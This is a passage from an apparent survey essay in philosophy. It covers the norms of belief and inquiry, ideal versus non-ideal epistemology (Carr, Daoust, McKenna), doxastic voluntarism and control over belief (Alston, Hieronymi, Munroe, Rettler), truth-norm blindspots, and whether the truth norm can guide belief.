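Begby replies that people can't simply go by the evidence they have, because they often need another inquiry to find out whether something *is* evidence. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the virus seemed to spread less easily among the young. In July 2020, however, Florida's health department reported that over 30 per cent of tests on under-18s were positive, about twice the adult rate. The figure was the result of a coding error, and the next week's was 13.4 per cent. Begby says the right response to the first report was to doubt it and investigate.

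That is good advice, but an evidentialist can give it too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone has a credence of 0.95 that the virus spreads less among the young. If she is right, the chance of such a report is 0.01, because it would take a serious error to produce one. If she is wrong, the chance is 0.1. Her credence should therefore fall to 0.0095 ÷ (0.0095 + 0.005), or about 0.66, and she has good reason to check the figures. While she waits, her existing evidence, including the evidence that made the report surprising, settles what she should believe.

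Friedman points out that even if norms of inquiry are practical, they would still greatly influence what people may believe and when. But they influence which questions people get round to, not which answers they should accept. If the window counter does overhear that the house is sold, her count gives her no reason to believe that it isn't. Jeremy Shipley, the third contributor to the symposium, suggests a small exception. He says that only evidence can support a belief, but practical reasons may help settle how much evidence is enough. Thorstad thinks his own view is compatible with this.

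Whether we call norms of inquiry practical also matters less than it seems. As Thorstad notes, people inquire out of curiosity, to plan for retirement or to settle a bet, and it would be odd if none of these reasons counted. The norms can be partly practical and still guide people in becoming less ignorant.

These norms can't take the place of norms of belief. Suppose the mother does everything they require. She watches the whole recording, checks where her daughter was, and has her sister watch it too. She really wants to know the truth, and she spends a sensible amount of time on it. She is still as sure as ever that her daughter is innocent. If the only norms were about what to do, there would be nothing to criticise, although her belief goes against the footage. Kornblith could say that her belief is unjustified because love, rather than the desire for truth, keeps it in place. But he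 would then be criticising the belief itself, not anything she did or failed to do.

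## Ideal requirements that bind whatever people can manage

The mother has now done everything a conscientious inquirer could do, but her belief is still open to criticism. Some philosophers explain this by saying that a norm of belief applies whether or not the believer can meet it, just as a sum can be wrong even if the person who did it could not have done better. On the strictest version of this view, the norms include ideal requirements that nobody meets, such as never forgetting any evidence.

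*Why Ideal Epistemology?* defends requirements of this kind. Carr thinks they apply to actual people, all of whom break them, and not only to imaginary superhuman thinkers. Ideal epistemology resembles physics on a frictionless plane in that it leaves out complications to study one thing at a time. But in her view the ideal norms are themselves real norms, not rough approximations to the real ones.

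She answers three complaints:

- Ideal theory changes the subject. By ordinary standards many people are rational, and by ideal standards nobody is. So ideal theorists must either reject our ordinary judgements or mean something else by "rational".
- "Ought" implies "can". People can't satisfy ideal requirements, so it can't be true that they ought to.
- Norms that everyone breaks are pointless. They don't separate a careful judge of evidence from a conspiracy theorist in a tinfoil hat, since both count as irrational.

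### Library books and forgotten evidence

Her answers rely on the linguist Angelika Kratzer's account of the word "ought". On this account, whether an "ought" sentence is true depends on two things that speakers usually leave unstated. One is a ranking of possibilities from better to worse, which might come from the law, the rules of a board game or a friend's preferences. The other is a set of circumstances that the speaker treats as fixed. A person ought to do something if she does it in all of the best possibilities that those circumstances allow.

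Suppose Kerry's library books are due by 6:00 p.m. She ought to return them by 6:00. But it is 5:40 and she is an hour away. Given that, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay a fine. She can't do both, but the two claims are consistent. Under the library's rules, it is always best if she returns the books on time and next best if she returns them late and pays the fine. The words "given that" exclude every possibility in which she is on time, so the best remaining ones are those in which she pays. Holding more circumstances fixed usually lowers the standard in this way.

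"Can" varies in meaning just as much. Carr says that she can grasp her ankles from a standing backbend, because her skeleton would allow it after a few years of stretching. She also says that she can't, because she would fall on her face if she tried it now.

She treats forgetting in the same way as lateness. People ought never to lose evidence, but if they have lost some, their credences ought to fit the evidence they remember. Some invented numbers show how far apart the two requirements can be. Tom has a credence of 0.5 that a mountain road is closed. On Monday a neighbour who is right 80 per cent of the time tells him that it is closed. On Tuesday another neighbour, who hasn't talked to the first and is right 60 per cent of the time, tells him that it is open. Tom's credence that the road is closed should now be

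(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.16 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 0.73.

By Wednesday Tom has forgotten Monday's conversation, and the evidence he remembers supports a credence of only 0.4. He ought to have a credence of 0.73 and, given that he has forgotten, he ought to have a credence of 0.4. Both statements are true, as they were about Kerry.

Carr concludes that ideal and non-ideal epistemologists rank states of belief in the same order and differ only in what they hold fixed. Non-ideal epistemologists hold some human limitations fixed, such as poor memory, and ideal epistemologists hold none fixed. This answers the complaint about changing the subject. It also answers the complaint about "can", because the ideal "ought" may imply little more than that a state of mind is possible in principle.

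On her view, even the non-ideal "ought" implies only a weak "can". People with somatoparaphrenia have the delusion that one of their limbs belongs to someone else, and they invent elaborate explanations when they see proof that it is theirs. We call them irrational, although in one sense they can't believe anything else. In a weaker sense they can, because they understand what it would be for the limb to be theirs.

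If ability matters so little, perhaps rationality requires knowing everything, including the number of blades of grass on Papineau's lawn. Carr replies that a norm of believing every truth makes no sense. Suppose a coin has landed heads and you are uncertain whether it did. Those are two truths, but if you came to believe both, you would no longer be uncertain, so the second would be false.

Ideal requirements may still have a point for people who fall short of them. A library's rules, for example, still apply to people who have broken one. Someone with an overdue book has to pay the fine, and someone who hasn't paid the fine has to answer calls from the collections agency. Carr suggests that the norms of rationality have a similar structure. Ideally, people start with reasonable credences and update them by conditionalisation. Someone who started with unreasonable credences should break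 the updating rule and adopt the credences that a reasonable starting point would have led to. Someone who has forgotten evidence should go by what she remembers.

But if people need only a ranking of imperfect states, it isn't obvious why anyone should study the perfect one. Amartya Sen raised this objection to ideal theories of justice, arguing that a hiker can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing which mountain is the tallest in the world.

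### Convention below the top of the ranking

Carr answers that only the top of the ranking is "normatively robust", meaning that judgements about it don't rest on convention or on certain unstated choices. A convention is a regularity that helps people coordinate when a different one would have served just as well, like driving on the left. The unstated choices, such as what to hold fixed, are ones that speakers could make in several ways, none of them privileged.

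Her argument starts from a picture much like Hannon and Woodard's, on which people criticise each other's beliefs so that they can trust each other's word. For that they need shared rules, though several sets of rules would do. One person may want to see 23 quokkas, all with black noses, before becoming 80 per cent confident that every quokka has one, while another may be content with 19. Neither is clearly the better judge, but they can rely on each other's conclusions only if they settle on the same standard.

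Limited minds also need a short list of rules for deduction. Dogramaci observes that we think a logic student rational if she sees at once that "p and q" implies "p", but not if she immediately accepts Peirce's law, even though both are truths of logic. Peirce's law says that if "if p then q" implies p, then p. Fleisher makes a similar point about inferring Fermat's Last Theorem in one step. Carr concludes that human limitations sometimes make ordinary standards stricter than ideal ones.

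Epistemologists who make allowances for human limitations usually excuse poor memory and slow reasoning, but not implicit bias or an inflated opinion of one's own driving. Yet many biases are just as universal as poor memory and slow reasoning, and people can improve their memories with mnemonics and their deductions with practice, just as they can reduce their biases. Carr concludes that the line between excused and unexcused limitations could have been drawn elsewhere.

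The usual standards for belief also ignore differences in ability between individuals. In ethics, what people owe depends on what they are able to do, so Jeff Bezos may have a duty to give away billions when other people do not. But we make no special allowance for a conspiracy theorist's bad reasoning. Carr thinks the reason is practical, because people could hardly coordinate on shared standards if they had to study each believer's psychology before judging their beliefs.

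An unlimited thinker could use every valid rule and wouldn't need a short list, so these sources of convention don't affect the ideal. Carr argues against dropping the ideal and treating all norms of belief as conventions. If the conventions are there to help people reach the truth, people with fewer limitations would do better with different ones. As the limitations disappear, the best conventions become the ideal norms, and no others would work as well.

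This is a strong argument, but I think it proves less than it seems to. Blurred boundaries needn't be arbitrary, just as dusk doesn't make the difference between day and night a convention. And once we have decided to hold Tom's forgetting fixed, the answer of 0.4 isn't a convention either.

The top of the ranking may also depend partly on convention. Suppose the mother had begun with a credence of only 0.00001 that her daughter had stolen something. Conditionalising on the footage would raise it to about 0.002. She would then obey the laws of probability and update perfectly while remaining almost certain that the girl was innocent. To criticise her, we have to say that her starting credence was unreasonable. Carr does require reasonable starting credences, but if the quokka argument is right, what counts as reasonable may be partly a matter of convention. Carr acknowledges in a footnote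 that some theories of ideal credence might then belong partly to non-ideal epistemology, though she says in another that she isn't convinced of the argument's conclusion. The requirements that most clearly avoid convention are those of logic and probability, which this mother meets.

### Results that hold only for perfect believers

Marc-Kevin Daoust replies to Carr in *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026). He argues that anyone who wants robust norms can't study only idealised believers, and must confirm that the central results also hold in other settings. He also argues that capturing the fundamental nature of epistemic normativity requires the kind of framework non-ideal epistemologists use.

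He seems to use "robust" roughly as scientists do, for a result that still holds when the assumptions change. A norm could be free of convention without being robust in that sense, so his demand for confirmation doesn't directly contradict Carr. But it does threaten her further claim that the ideal shows what rationality fundamentally is. Physicists trust the frictionless plane because a little friction changes the result only a little. If a few limitations changed the norms of belief a great deal, the perfect believer would be a poor guide to rationality in general.

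Some norms do change a great deal. Schwarz, in *DiPaolo on second best epistemology*, gives the example of dividing a restaurant bill. An ideal thinker never gets the sum wrong, so checking it would waste time, but the rest of us should sometimes check. This norm isn't a relaxed version of an ideal one. Daoust, in *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals*, describes someone who takes a famous psychological test and judges, as about 80 per cent of participants did, that a woman named Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When this person learns of her mistake, she should rely more on other people for questions about probability. An ideal thinker could never be in her position, because he could never know that he had made such a mistake.

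Carr allows for norms like these, and she agrees that the second-best state of belief needn't be the one most like the best. She and Daoust disagree about whether any such norms are fundamental. Double-checking doesn't seem to be a convention by Carr's own definition, because no alternative custom would serve fallible people equally well. How often to check may be conventional, but any fallible thinker who wants the truth has reason to check sometimes. This supports Daoust's claim that part of what is fundamental shows up only in imperfect believers.

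### Misleading surroundings

Robin McKenna's case for non-ideal epistemology comes from political philosophy. Charles Mills complained that followers of John Rawls describe a perfectly just society and treat the actual one as a simple deviation from it. In *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory in Epistemology*, McKenna and Dunne make the same complaint about theories of belief. Ideal theorists, they say, play down differences in power, the limits of human minds, oppressive institutions and widespread misconceptions. Philosophers who ignore these conditions lack the tools to understand what goes wrong in actual inquiry, and they may give bad advice. For example, some argue that democratic institutions are especially good at producing knowledge. This may be true of ideal democracies but is much less likely to be true of existing ones.

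McKenna's target is broader than the view Carr defends. A theory of how ordinary people learn from newspapers would be non-ideal by Carr's definition as long as most people could follow it, but McKenna would still object if it assumed that the newspapers were honest. A perfect reasoner, on the other hand, could live among dishonest newspapers and allow for their dishonesty. The charge of bad advice therefore applies to people who tell ordinary believers to behave like perfect ones, and Carr doesn't do that. Similarly, the library's rules don't require Kerry to race back for 6:00 when she is an hour away. In *Non-Ideal Epistemology* (2023), McKenna also grants that idealised pictures may suit foundational questions, such as what knowledge is, and objects to them mainly when epistemologists turn to practical problems.

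Simion objects from the other side that psychologists and sociologists should study how people actually form beliefs, while epistemologists should study how people ought to form them. McKenna concedes part of this, since he suspects that many non-ideal epistemologists are mainly interested in actual practices. Brett Karlan's view, which McKenna and Dunne report, supplies a better reply. He says that any useful answer to "How should I reason?" must take account of limited cognitive resources, and that question is about what people ought to do.

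### A demand or only a measure

The account of "ought" explains how it can be true that people ought to do what they can't, but not why they should care. Carr compares measuring ourselves against ideal rationality with measuring ourselves against celebrity beauty standards, which we can do even if we always find ourselves unlovely. But someone can fall far short of those standards and have no reason to do anything about it. Her wider picture does offer a reason to care about rationality, which is that it helps people reach the truth. But she takes truth to be the ultimate goal of belief without explaining what would give that goal authority over someone indifferent to it, as Kelly is to whether Russell was left-handed.

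Even people who care about truth can't always be motivated by an ideal requirement. Ideally, Hughes ought to be certain of his unproved theorem, but he doesn't know that it is a theorem. For all he can tell, he ought to be certain that it is false. Wanting to satisfy the requirement might lead him to look for a proof, but it can't guide his belief about the theorem until someone finds one. Until then, the requirement only measures how far he is from a perfect believer.

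The mother, by contrast, knows well enough what the footage supports. She will go on believing in her daughter's innocence, and given that, the analogy with the library suggests she also ought to distrust her own judgement on the subject and let her sister decide whether to leave the girl in charge of the till at the family shop. Concern for the truth could move her to do that, even though it can't move her to give up the belief. On Carr's account, though, this requirement falls below the top of the ranking, and Carr thinks convention helps to determine what people ought to do at those lower levels.

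## How much control a norm of belief requires

Ideal requirements may apply to people who could meet them only in principle, but we usually require more than an in-principle ability before we hold somebody to a duty. *Controlling our Reasons* compares Tom, who kicks you, with Julia, whose leg goes into a spasm and hits you, and Sally, who has a headache. Tom ought not to have kicked you, but nobody would say that Julia ought not to have had a spasm, or that Sally ought not to have a headache, unless she caused it by drinking. If beliefs are more like headaches than kicks, the mother's belief in her daughter's innocence may be unfortunate, but it doesn't break a duty.

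### Alston's argument

In 1988 William Alston used this idea against a popular account of justification, on which a person's belief is justified if she breaks no duty in holding it. Perrine, in *Strong Internalism, Doxastic Involuntarism, and the Costs of Compatibilism*, sets out Alston's reasoning in steps that come to this:

1. A large share of people's beliefs are justified, including most of what they perceive, remember and learn from others.
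2. If justification is a matter of meeting duties, then people have duties about all of those beliefs.
3. People have duties only about what is under their voluntary control.
4. Only a small share of their beliefs is under their voluntary control.
5. So justification isn't a matter of meeting duties.

The argument is compatible with people controlling a few of their beliefs, as long as they control far fewer than they justifiably hold. Perrine points out that it also counts against duties that need not concern justification, such as a duty to reconsider when an equally well-informed person disagrees.

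Step 4 depends on what counts as control. Alston distinguished four kinds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with examples much like these:

| Kind of control | Outside belief | With belief |
|---|---|---|
| Basic control: deciding is enough | Picturing a pine tree | Believing on the spot that the United States is still a British colony, if anyone could |
| Non-basic immediate control: one uninterrupted act is enough if the world cooperates | Turning on a light | Opening a book to find out the first word on page 3 |
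| Long-range control: a project over months or years brings about the result | Getting fit for a marathon | Reading only one party's newspapers in order to come to share its views |
| Indirect influence: other acts affect the result, usually without any plan to | Becoming more patient through looking after children | Spending time with relatives who disagree about politics, and coming to see their point |

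Alston thought people lack basic and immediate control over their beliefs, and their long-range control is unreliable. They do have indirect influence, but he didn't think it was enough to support duties to believe particular things. Richard Feldman found an exception. He can make himself believe that his office light is off by switching it off. But this works only for beliefs about things people can change, and the mother can't change whether her daughter stole.

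Alston supported his claim about basic control by asking readers whether they could believe, just by deciding to, that the United States is still a colony of Great Britain. Most people can't, even if they imagine that someone will pay them $500 million for it. On less clear questions, people do talk about deciding what to believe. Alston replied that one side usually strikes them as better supported, and they believe it without choosing to. Otherwise they only accept the claim, meaning that they act and reason as if it were true without believing it. In *The Evidentialist Approach to the Problem of Doxastic Control and Epistemic Normativity* (2026, in Russian), Khort gives the example of physicists who use the mathematics of the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics without believing the philosophical claims that go with it.

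### Why people can't believe at will

Alston took this inability to be a fact about human psychology. Other philosophers think it follows from what a belief is. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that if you could believe things at will, you could believe them whether or not they were true, and you would know that you could. You would then have to consider a state of mind your belief while knowing that you had acquired it without regard to its truth. But believing something means taking it to be true, so Williams doubted that you could consider such a state a belief.

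Jonathan Bennett replied to Williams by imagining the Credamites, who can sometimes acquire a belief at will but immediately forget how they got it and think it came from evidence. Bennett's story is consistent, so Williams hadn't shown that believing at will is impossible for all possible minds. Barbara Winters defended a more modest claim, which the Credamites don't refute. She held that nobody can think both that she has a particular belief and that its origin and persistence have nothing to do with its truth.

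Pamela Hieronymi argues that nobody can believe voluntarily, if doing something voluntarily means doing it directly for any reason that makes it worth doing. To believe that the girl stole is to have settled the question of whether she stole. The footage bears on that question, but a reward bears only on whether the belief would be good to have. Most reasons that make a belief worth having don't bear on the question it settles, so nobody can believe directly for those reasons. Her argument doesn't depend on what believers know about themselves.

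A few cases may escape this argument. Rik Peels imagines a perfect mind-reader who promises you $10 if you come to believe within a minute that you will get $10. The belief would make itself true, so the reward does bear on whether it is true. Khort gives a version with 1,000 roubles but denies that it shows control, arguing that a desire can never be a basis for taking something to be true. Blake Roeber gives a more ordinary example. As you walk towards a blurred road sign, your evidence may at some point support believing that it says "Exit 15" exactly as well as it supports having no opinion, and Roeber thinks you can then do either at will. Even if Peels and Roeber are both right, these cases are too rare to trouble Alston. They also don't help with the mother, whose evidence isn't balanced and whose belief won't make itself true.

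Munroe's *Why Can't We Just Believe What We Want?* (2025) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on any theory of what belief is. It starts from the fact that belief isn't the only state people can't produce at will. You can imagine playing billiards with David Hume in 1733, but you can't make yourself seem to remember it. You can picture the words on this page wiggling, but you can't make yourself seem to see them wiggle. Munroe explains all these limits in the same way:

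- The brain uses much the same machinery to imagine events as to remember or perceive them, and the same concepts to suppose a claim as to believe it. Thoughts therefore don't come labelled as memories, beliefs or fantasies, and the mind has to work out which they are.
- One of its clues is fluency, or how easily a thought comes. Real memories tend to come more easily than invented scenes, and claims that fit what a person already thinks come more easily than arbitrary ones.
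- A thought that comes easily tends to bring a feeling of certainty, and the mind then treats it as a belief. Without that feeling, it remains something the person is merely considering.
- People have no direct control over how fluent a thought is, and having to force it makes it less fluent. The harder someone tries to believe an arbitrary claim, the less it feels like something she believes.

Telling yourself firmly that you believe the claim doesn't avoid this, because that is another thought the mind has to classify in the same way.

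There is good evidence that fluency affects what people take to be true. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that people who had read that a Scotsman's pleated skirt is called a sari were later more confident that this was true, even if they could correctly answer "kilt" when asked. But this doesn't show that a lack of fluency is what stops people from believing at will, which transparency might explain just as well. Munroe's account does suggest how the mother's belief might have lasted. If she has thought for fifteen years that her daughter would never steal, the thought must come very easily.

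### Beliefs that respond to reasons

Perhaps people can control their beliefs without being able to choose them. Ryan imagines driving past a woman and child walking down the road. She couldn't bring herself to run them over, even for a million dollars, yet she drives on freely. So the fact that nobody could believe that the sky is green for a million dollars may not show that people lack control over their beliefs.

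Matthias Steup develops this idea from compatibilism, the view that an action can be free even if earlier causes made it inevitable. On this view, an action's freedom depends on the sort of process that produced it, and one popular test is whether that process responds to reasons. In Perrine's version for beliefs, a person controls a belief if, in similar situations, she would tend to have it when her reasons supported it and not otherwise. Perrine believes that he has hands, for example, but he would stop believing it if he woke up with bandages at his elbows and nothing beyond them. Most beliefs from perception and memory pass this test, so step 4 of Alston's argument would be false. Steup thinks it is mere chauvinism to say that responding to practical reasons makes people free but responding to evidence doesn't.

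Meg Schmitt objected that there are also reasons why people have the eye colour they do, though nobody controls that. Perrine answers that these reasons are only causes. A gene may cause blue eyes without counting in favour of having them, whereas evidence counts in favour of a belief.

Others reach a similar conclusion without claiming that belief is voluntary. Conor McHugh thinks people are free in their beliefs in the way they are free in their intentions, which they can revise in response to reasons. Hieronymi holds that people are answerable for their beliefs because a belief is their own answer to a question. Kearl describes Tia, who draws 99 balls from an urn of 100, sees that they are all black, and becomes confident that the last one is black too. Ham also draws 99 black balls, but he becomes confident that the last one is black because a hammer hits him on the head. Tia has control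 over her confidence and Ham doesn't, though neither of them chose to be confident. Her confidence comes from her belief that the last ball is black if the others were, and that belief responds to evidence. Kearl adds that people don't usually choose their intentions either, and nobody concludes from this that they can't control what they do.

The mother is a hard case for this account, because she would believe in her daughter's innocence whatever the footage showed. On this account, if she can't control her belief, no duty applies to it. More biased beliefs respond less to reasons, so they would be less open to criticism as breaches of duty. Defenders of the account can avoid this result by requiring only a general capacity to respond to reasons, which the mother seems to have, since she would surely accept the same footage of somebody else's child. But then they have to say how general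 this capacity must be, since she may be excellent at judging evidence about strangers, fair at judging it about friends and unable to judge it about her daughter.

Perrine's own objection is that the account conflicts with strong internalism, the view that what a person ought to believe depends only on facts she can access by introspection and reflection. Suppose that a screen flashes a square, and Julius sees it and believes that it is a square. He has no reason to doubt this, so by most internalist principles he ought to believe it. But unknown to Julius, his mind has malfunctioned, and he would have believed that the shape was a square even if he had seen a circle. His belief doesn't respond to reasons, so it isn't under his control. If duties require control, it isn't true that he ought to believe that the shape is a square, and he can't discover this by reflection.

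Internalists could adopt a mixed view, on which responsiveness to reasons determines whether a person has any duties about a belief, and facts she can access determine what those duties are. Perrine replies that they would then lose one of internalism's main attractions, that people can work out from their own point of view what they ought to believe. Julius can't work that out if he can't tell whether any duty applies to him.

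The objection affects only internalists who also think that duties require control. Julius's case may be a reason for them to give up that requirement, since he believes exactly what he should, given what he sees. It would be strange to deny this because of what he would have believed about a circle.

### Influence through reflection

Peels thinks that responding to reasons isn't enough for responsibility. If someone's beliefs responded to reasons but she couldn't influence them, for example by gathering evidence or becoming more open-minded, we wouldn't hold her responsible for them. For Peels, a person believes responsibly if she had control over things that influenced her belief and either met her intellectual duties in forming it or has an excuse.

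Rettler's *In defense of doxastic blame* (2017) reaches a similar view by considering what blame involves. When we grade someone, we only compare her with a standard, but when we blame her, we also demand that she acknowledge a failure. Small children and dogs respond to evidence, but we don't blame a child for believing that there are monsters in the closet, or a dog for treating a regular visitor as a threat, because neither can recognise that the belief rests on bad grounds and revise it for that reason. Rettler concludes that we can legitimately blame someone for a belief only if she can deliberately reflect on it in a way that influences whether she holds it. She needn't actually have reflected, just as people have some control over their weight even if they never diet.

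Reflection may have no effect on a belief, or may make it worse, as when someone thinks of new reasons for an old prejudice. Rettler therefore adds that the influence must improve the belief. On this view, we may blame the mother for her belief if careful reflection could weaken it, whether or not she reflects. If it couldn't, we may not blame her, though we may still judge the belief harshly.

Rettler thinks people have reflective control over only some of their beliefs, and she agrees with Alston that we should reject the idea that justification is a matter of duty.

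Odoj (2025), in *Doxastic Responsibility and the Challenge of Doxastic Voluntarism*, argues that people need some influence over their beliefs if we are to hold them responsible for their actions. She presents three claims that seem true but can't all be:

1. People have no influence over their beliefs.
2. People have the right to act on their beliefs.
3. People are sometimes to blame for acting on their beliefs, even though they don't blame themselves.

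Clifford's shipowner sincerely believed that his ship was sound. If he couldn't help believing this, and had a right to act on it, it is hard to see how he could be to blame for sending the ship out. Odoj rejects the claim that he couldn't help believing it. She thinks that people are responsible for their beliefs because they can deceive themselves, and can also monitor and control their own thinking. This lets her keep the traditional idea that freedom requires alternatives, since a person who could have either deceived herself or refrained had an alternative.

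This suits the shipowner, who talked himself out of his doubts, and perhaps the mother too. It is less clear how it applies to a belief that nobody is tempted to distort. Someone who misreads a bus timetable in a hurry isn't deceiving herself, though we might still tell her that she should have looked more carefully. That criticism concerns how she read the timetable rather than her belief, and Alston never denied that people can control how carefully they look.

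### Duties of a role and norms for states

Feldman accepted that people often can't control their beliefs but denied that this frees them from duties. Some duties come with a role. Teachers, for example, ought to explain things clearly even if they are too incompetent to do so. Feldman thought that being a believer is also a role ("It is our plight to be believers. We ought to do it right") and that its duty is to follow the evidence.

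Rettler objects that people usually choose to become teachers or parents and then have some control over how well they do it, whereas nobody chooses to be a believer. Feldman had pointed out that we praise people for beauty, which they don't control, but Rettler considers this a kind of grading, like calling someone tall. Her objection shows that having a role isn't enough to make blame fair, but it doesn't rule out role duties. She allows that people may have duties about belief that they can't be blamed for failing to meet.

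Chrisman avoids the comparison with roles, because his rules of criticism apply to states rather than to people. A belief can break such a rule even if the believer has no control over it, just as a clock can. Perrine suggests a dilemma for views of this kind. If "the belief ought to fit the evidence" places a requirement on the believer, Alston's question about control returns. If it doesn't, it isn't the kind of duty Alston was discussing. Chrisman can accept a version of the first option, because the requirements that follow from his norms are to act, for example by checking one's sources, and people do control their actions. In the mother's case, her belief ought to change, so she and her family ought to do what they can to change it.

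Khort adopts Feldman's view but admits that it ignores long-term duties and lets people meet their duty on artificially limited evidence. He thinks social mechanisms make up for these faults, at least in science, where norms belong to systems of inquiry rather than to individuals. This is plausible for a laboratory whose members check each other's results, but less so for the mother. Even if her neighbours check what she says and the community ends up with an accurate picture of the theft, her own belief will still go against the evidence.

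### Whether there are reasons to believe at all

Some philosophers go further than Alston and argue that if people can't believe at will, nothing can be a reason for them to believe anything. A reason, in the relevant sense, counts in favour of doing something. If forming a belief isn't something people do, there can be no reasons to believe, and therefore no duties to believe either.

This sounds less outrageous when compared with sleep. When a doctor gives you a reason to get more sleep, you have a reason to go to bed earlier and turn off the light. It seems unnecessary to add that you have a reason to perform the act of falling asleep, since there is no such act. Similarly, the footage supports the claim that the daughter stole, but it doesn't support an act of believing it. On this view, the mother can have duties to act, such as watching the footage again, and a duty to become someone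 who is sensitive to evidence, but she has no duty to believe that her daughter stole.

One answer is that reasons apply to more than actions. The teeth of Worsnip's tiger are a good reason to be afraid, and fear isn't an action. If there can be reasons for fear, there should be reasons for belief too. Those who think reasons apply only to actions could reply that the teeth make fear fitting but aren't a reason in their sense. Most of Alston's critics can accept this, since they need only claim that evidence makes a belief fitting and that a person who believes without evidence has gone wrong.

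We also criticise people for believing the right thing for the wrong reason. In *Controlling our Reasons*, Tom learns that Smith is incompetent, but he believes that Smith is a bad politician only because Smith dresses badly. We would tell Tom not to believe it for that reason, though we wouldn't want him to stop believing it. A duty to gather more evidence doesn't explain this criticism, because he already has the evidence he needs. The criticism doesn't have to be about his character either, since he may be sensible on every other subject. The simplest explanation is that Smith's incompetence is a reason to believe that he is a bad politician and the way he dresses isn't.

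*Controlling our Reasons* uses examples like this to argue that people control the reasons for which they believe, because they are accountable for those reasons and accountable only for what they control. But one could also argue that if Tom is accountable for his reason, accountability can't require choice, because people can't choose which reason to believe something for, any more than they can choose to believe it.

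### A truth that nobody can truly believe

All these disputes involve the principle that "ought" implies "can". Mizrahi argues that it fails for belief, because there could be something a person ought to believe but can't. The principle seems appealing largely because it is unfair to blame people for what they can't help, which may be a reason to accept it for blame but not for every "ought". On Carr's account, an ideal "ought" implies only possibility in principle. Bykvist and Hattiangadi (2007), in *Does thought imply ought?*, found a case in which the truth norm seems to violate even that weak version.

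Under some norms of belief, a person ought to believe a claim if and only if it is true. Nobody could believe every truth, but philosophers can avoid this problem by restricting the norm to claims the person is considering. Sentences such as "It is raining and nobody believes that it is raining" pose a harder problem. Suppose a shower has just started, nobody has noticed, and Ana, who is indoors with the curtains closed, wonders whether that sentence is true.

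1. It is raining and nobody believes it, so the sentence is true.
2. According to the norm, Ana ought to believe it.
3. Suppose that she does. She then believes that it is raining, so it isn't true that nobody believes this, and the sentence is false.
4. According to the norm, it is no longer the case that she ought to believe it.
5. If she gives up the belief that it is raining, and nobody else has noticed the rain, the sentence is true again and she ought to believe it again.

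The norm therefore applies to Ana only as long as she doesn't do what it requires. Better memory or intelligence wouldn't help her, because even an unlimited thinker couldn't believe the sentence and be right. Roy Sorensen called such propositions blindspots, and "There are no believers" is another example.

One possible reply is that Ana *can* believe the sentence, as step 3 assumes, so the norm doesn't require anything impossible. But the norm requires this belief because the sentence is true, and she can't believe it while it is true. Another reply is to restrict the norm again, to claims that the person could truly believe. This removes the problem, but then a claim's truth is no longer enough to make it something she ought to believe, even when she is considering it. Shah and Velleman's standard, on which a belief is correct if and only if it is true, needs no restriction, because any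 belief in Ana's sentence would be false and therefore incorrect. The case refutes the step from "this would be true" to "you ought to believe it".

A popular way to avoid the problem is to replace "ought" with "may", so that a person may believe a claim if and only if it is true. Suppose it is raining and nobody believes it is. Ana may then believe the claim "it is raining and nobody believes it is", but her believing it makes it false, so she loses the permission. This is odd but harmless, since she doesn't have to use the permission and can comply by not believing the claim. The norm still forbids false beliefs, and it doesn't require anyone to believe more truths than they can.

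The drawback is that the truth norm never requires anyone to believe anything. Simion's city doctor, who could easily have found out what causes ulcers, would comply with it by having no opinion about ulcers. If the daughter did steal, the mother could comply by suspending judgement for the rest of her life, however much evidence she saw. Most people would think she was still getting something wrong.

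The evidence norm could supply the missing requirement. If the mother is considering whether her daughter stole and has seen excellent evidence that she did, she ought to believe it. But blindspots are a problem for this norm too. Suppose a reliable friend phones Ana and says, "It's raining and nobody believes it except me, not even you." Before she reacts, this is good evidence that it is raining and that she doesn't believe it. She can't sensibly believe both. She would naturally believe that it is raining and conclude that the rest of what he said has just become false. So a norm that required her to believe whatever her evidence supported would need an exception for claims about her own current beliefs.

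### What would settle these disputes

A single person who formed a belief at will, knew how she had formed it and went on relying on it would refute the claim that people can't believe at will. It would be hard to show that she believed the claim and didn't merely accept it. Whether any mind could have such a belief depends on whether philosophers can describe one without contradiction, and the Credamites show only that believing at will is possible for people who forget how they formed the belief. Munroe's explanation could be tested more directly. If it is right, people who try to believe an arbitrary claim should come closer to succeeding after reading it many times.

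We can test whether a norm of belief presupposes control by imagining that we learned nothing could change the mother's mind. If we would then stop saying that she ought to change it, we had been assuming that she could. If we would only stop blaming her, then blame requires control but the norm doesn't. Philosophers react differently to such cases, and experiments on how people judge control over belief may help. Rettler's proposal also depends on how often deliberate reflection improves beliefs, which is a question for psychologists.

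The claim that there are no reasons to believe depends on whether there are reasons for fear, admiration and other states that aren't actions. The choice between "ought" and "may" depends on whether someone who has considered a question and has ample evidence does anything wrong by having no view. If she does, a truth norm that only permits belief can't explain why, so we need another norm.

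## Whether the norm of truth can guide belief

The truth norm would face another problem even if people could believe things at will. Suppose the mother resolves to believe only what is true about her daughter. To work out what this requires, she must first know whether the girl stole, which is what she wanted to find out.

Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss turned this into an argument in 2009, while arguing against the view that thought is essentially subject to norms. They think that rules for guiding people have the form "Do this when that condition holds". To follow such a rule, and not merely conform to it by accident, a person has to accept the rule, form a belief about whether the condition holds, and act because of both. "Buy low and sell high" works like this:

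1. A trader accepts the rule.
2. He looks up the price of copper and comes to believe that it is low.
3. Because of the rule and this belief, he buys copper.

"Believe what is true" ought to work in the same way:

1. The mother accepts the rule.
2. She considers whether its condition holds for the claim that her daughter stole. The condition is that her daughter stole, and suppose she comes to believe that it holds.
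3. Because of the rule and this belief, she comes to believe that her daughter stole.

The mother already believed the claim at step 2, so step 3 adds nothing. The trader, by contrast, can believe that copper is cheap without having bought any. Replacing "ought" with "may" doesn't help, because the mother can't tell whether she may believe the claim until she has settled whether it is true. McHugh and Whiting state the problem for this permissive version of the norm in *Recent Work on the Normativity of Belief*.

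### Too late, and nothing new

Glüer and Wikforss object that the truth norm comes too late, because a person can apply it only after forming the belief it was supposed to influence. They also object that it never recommends anything new. Whatever the mother concludes about her daughter, the norm, as she applies it, recommends believing that. They compare it to an oracle whose only advice is to work out the answer yourself.

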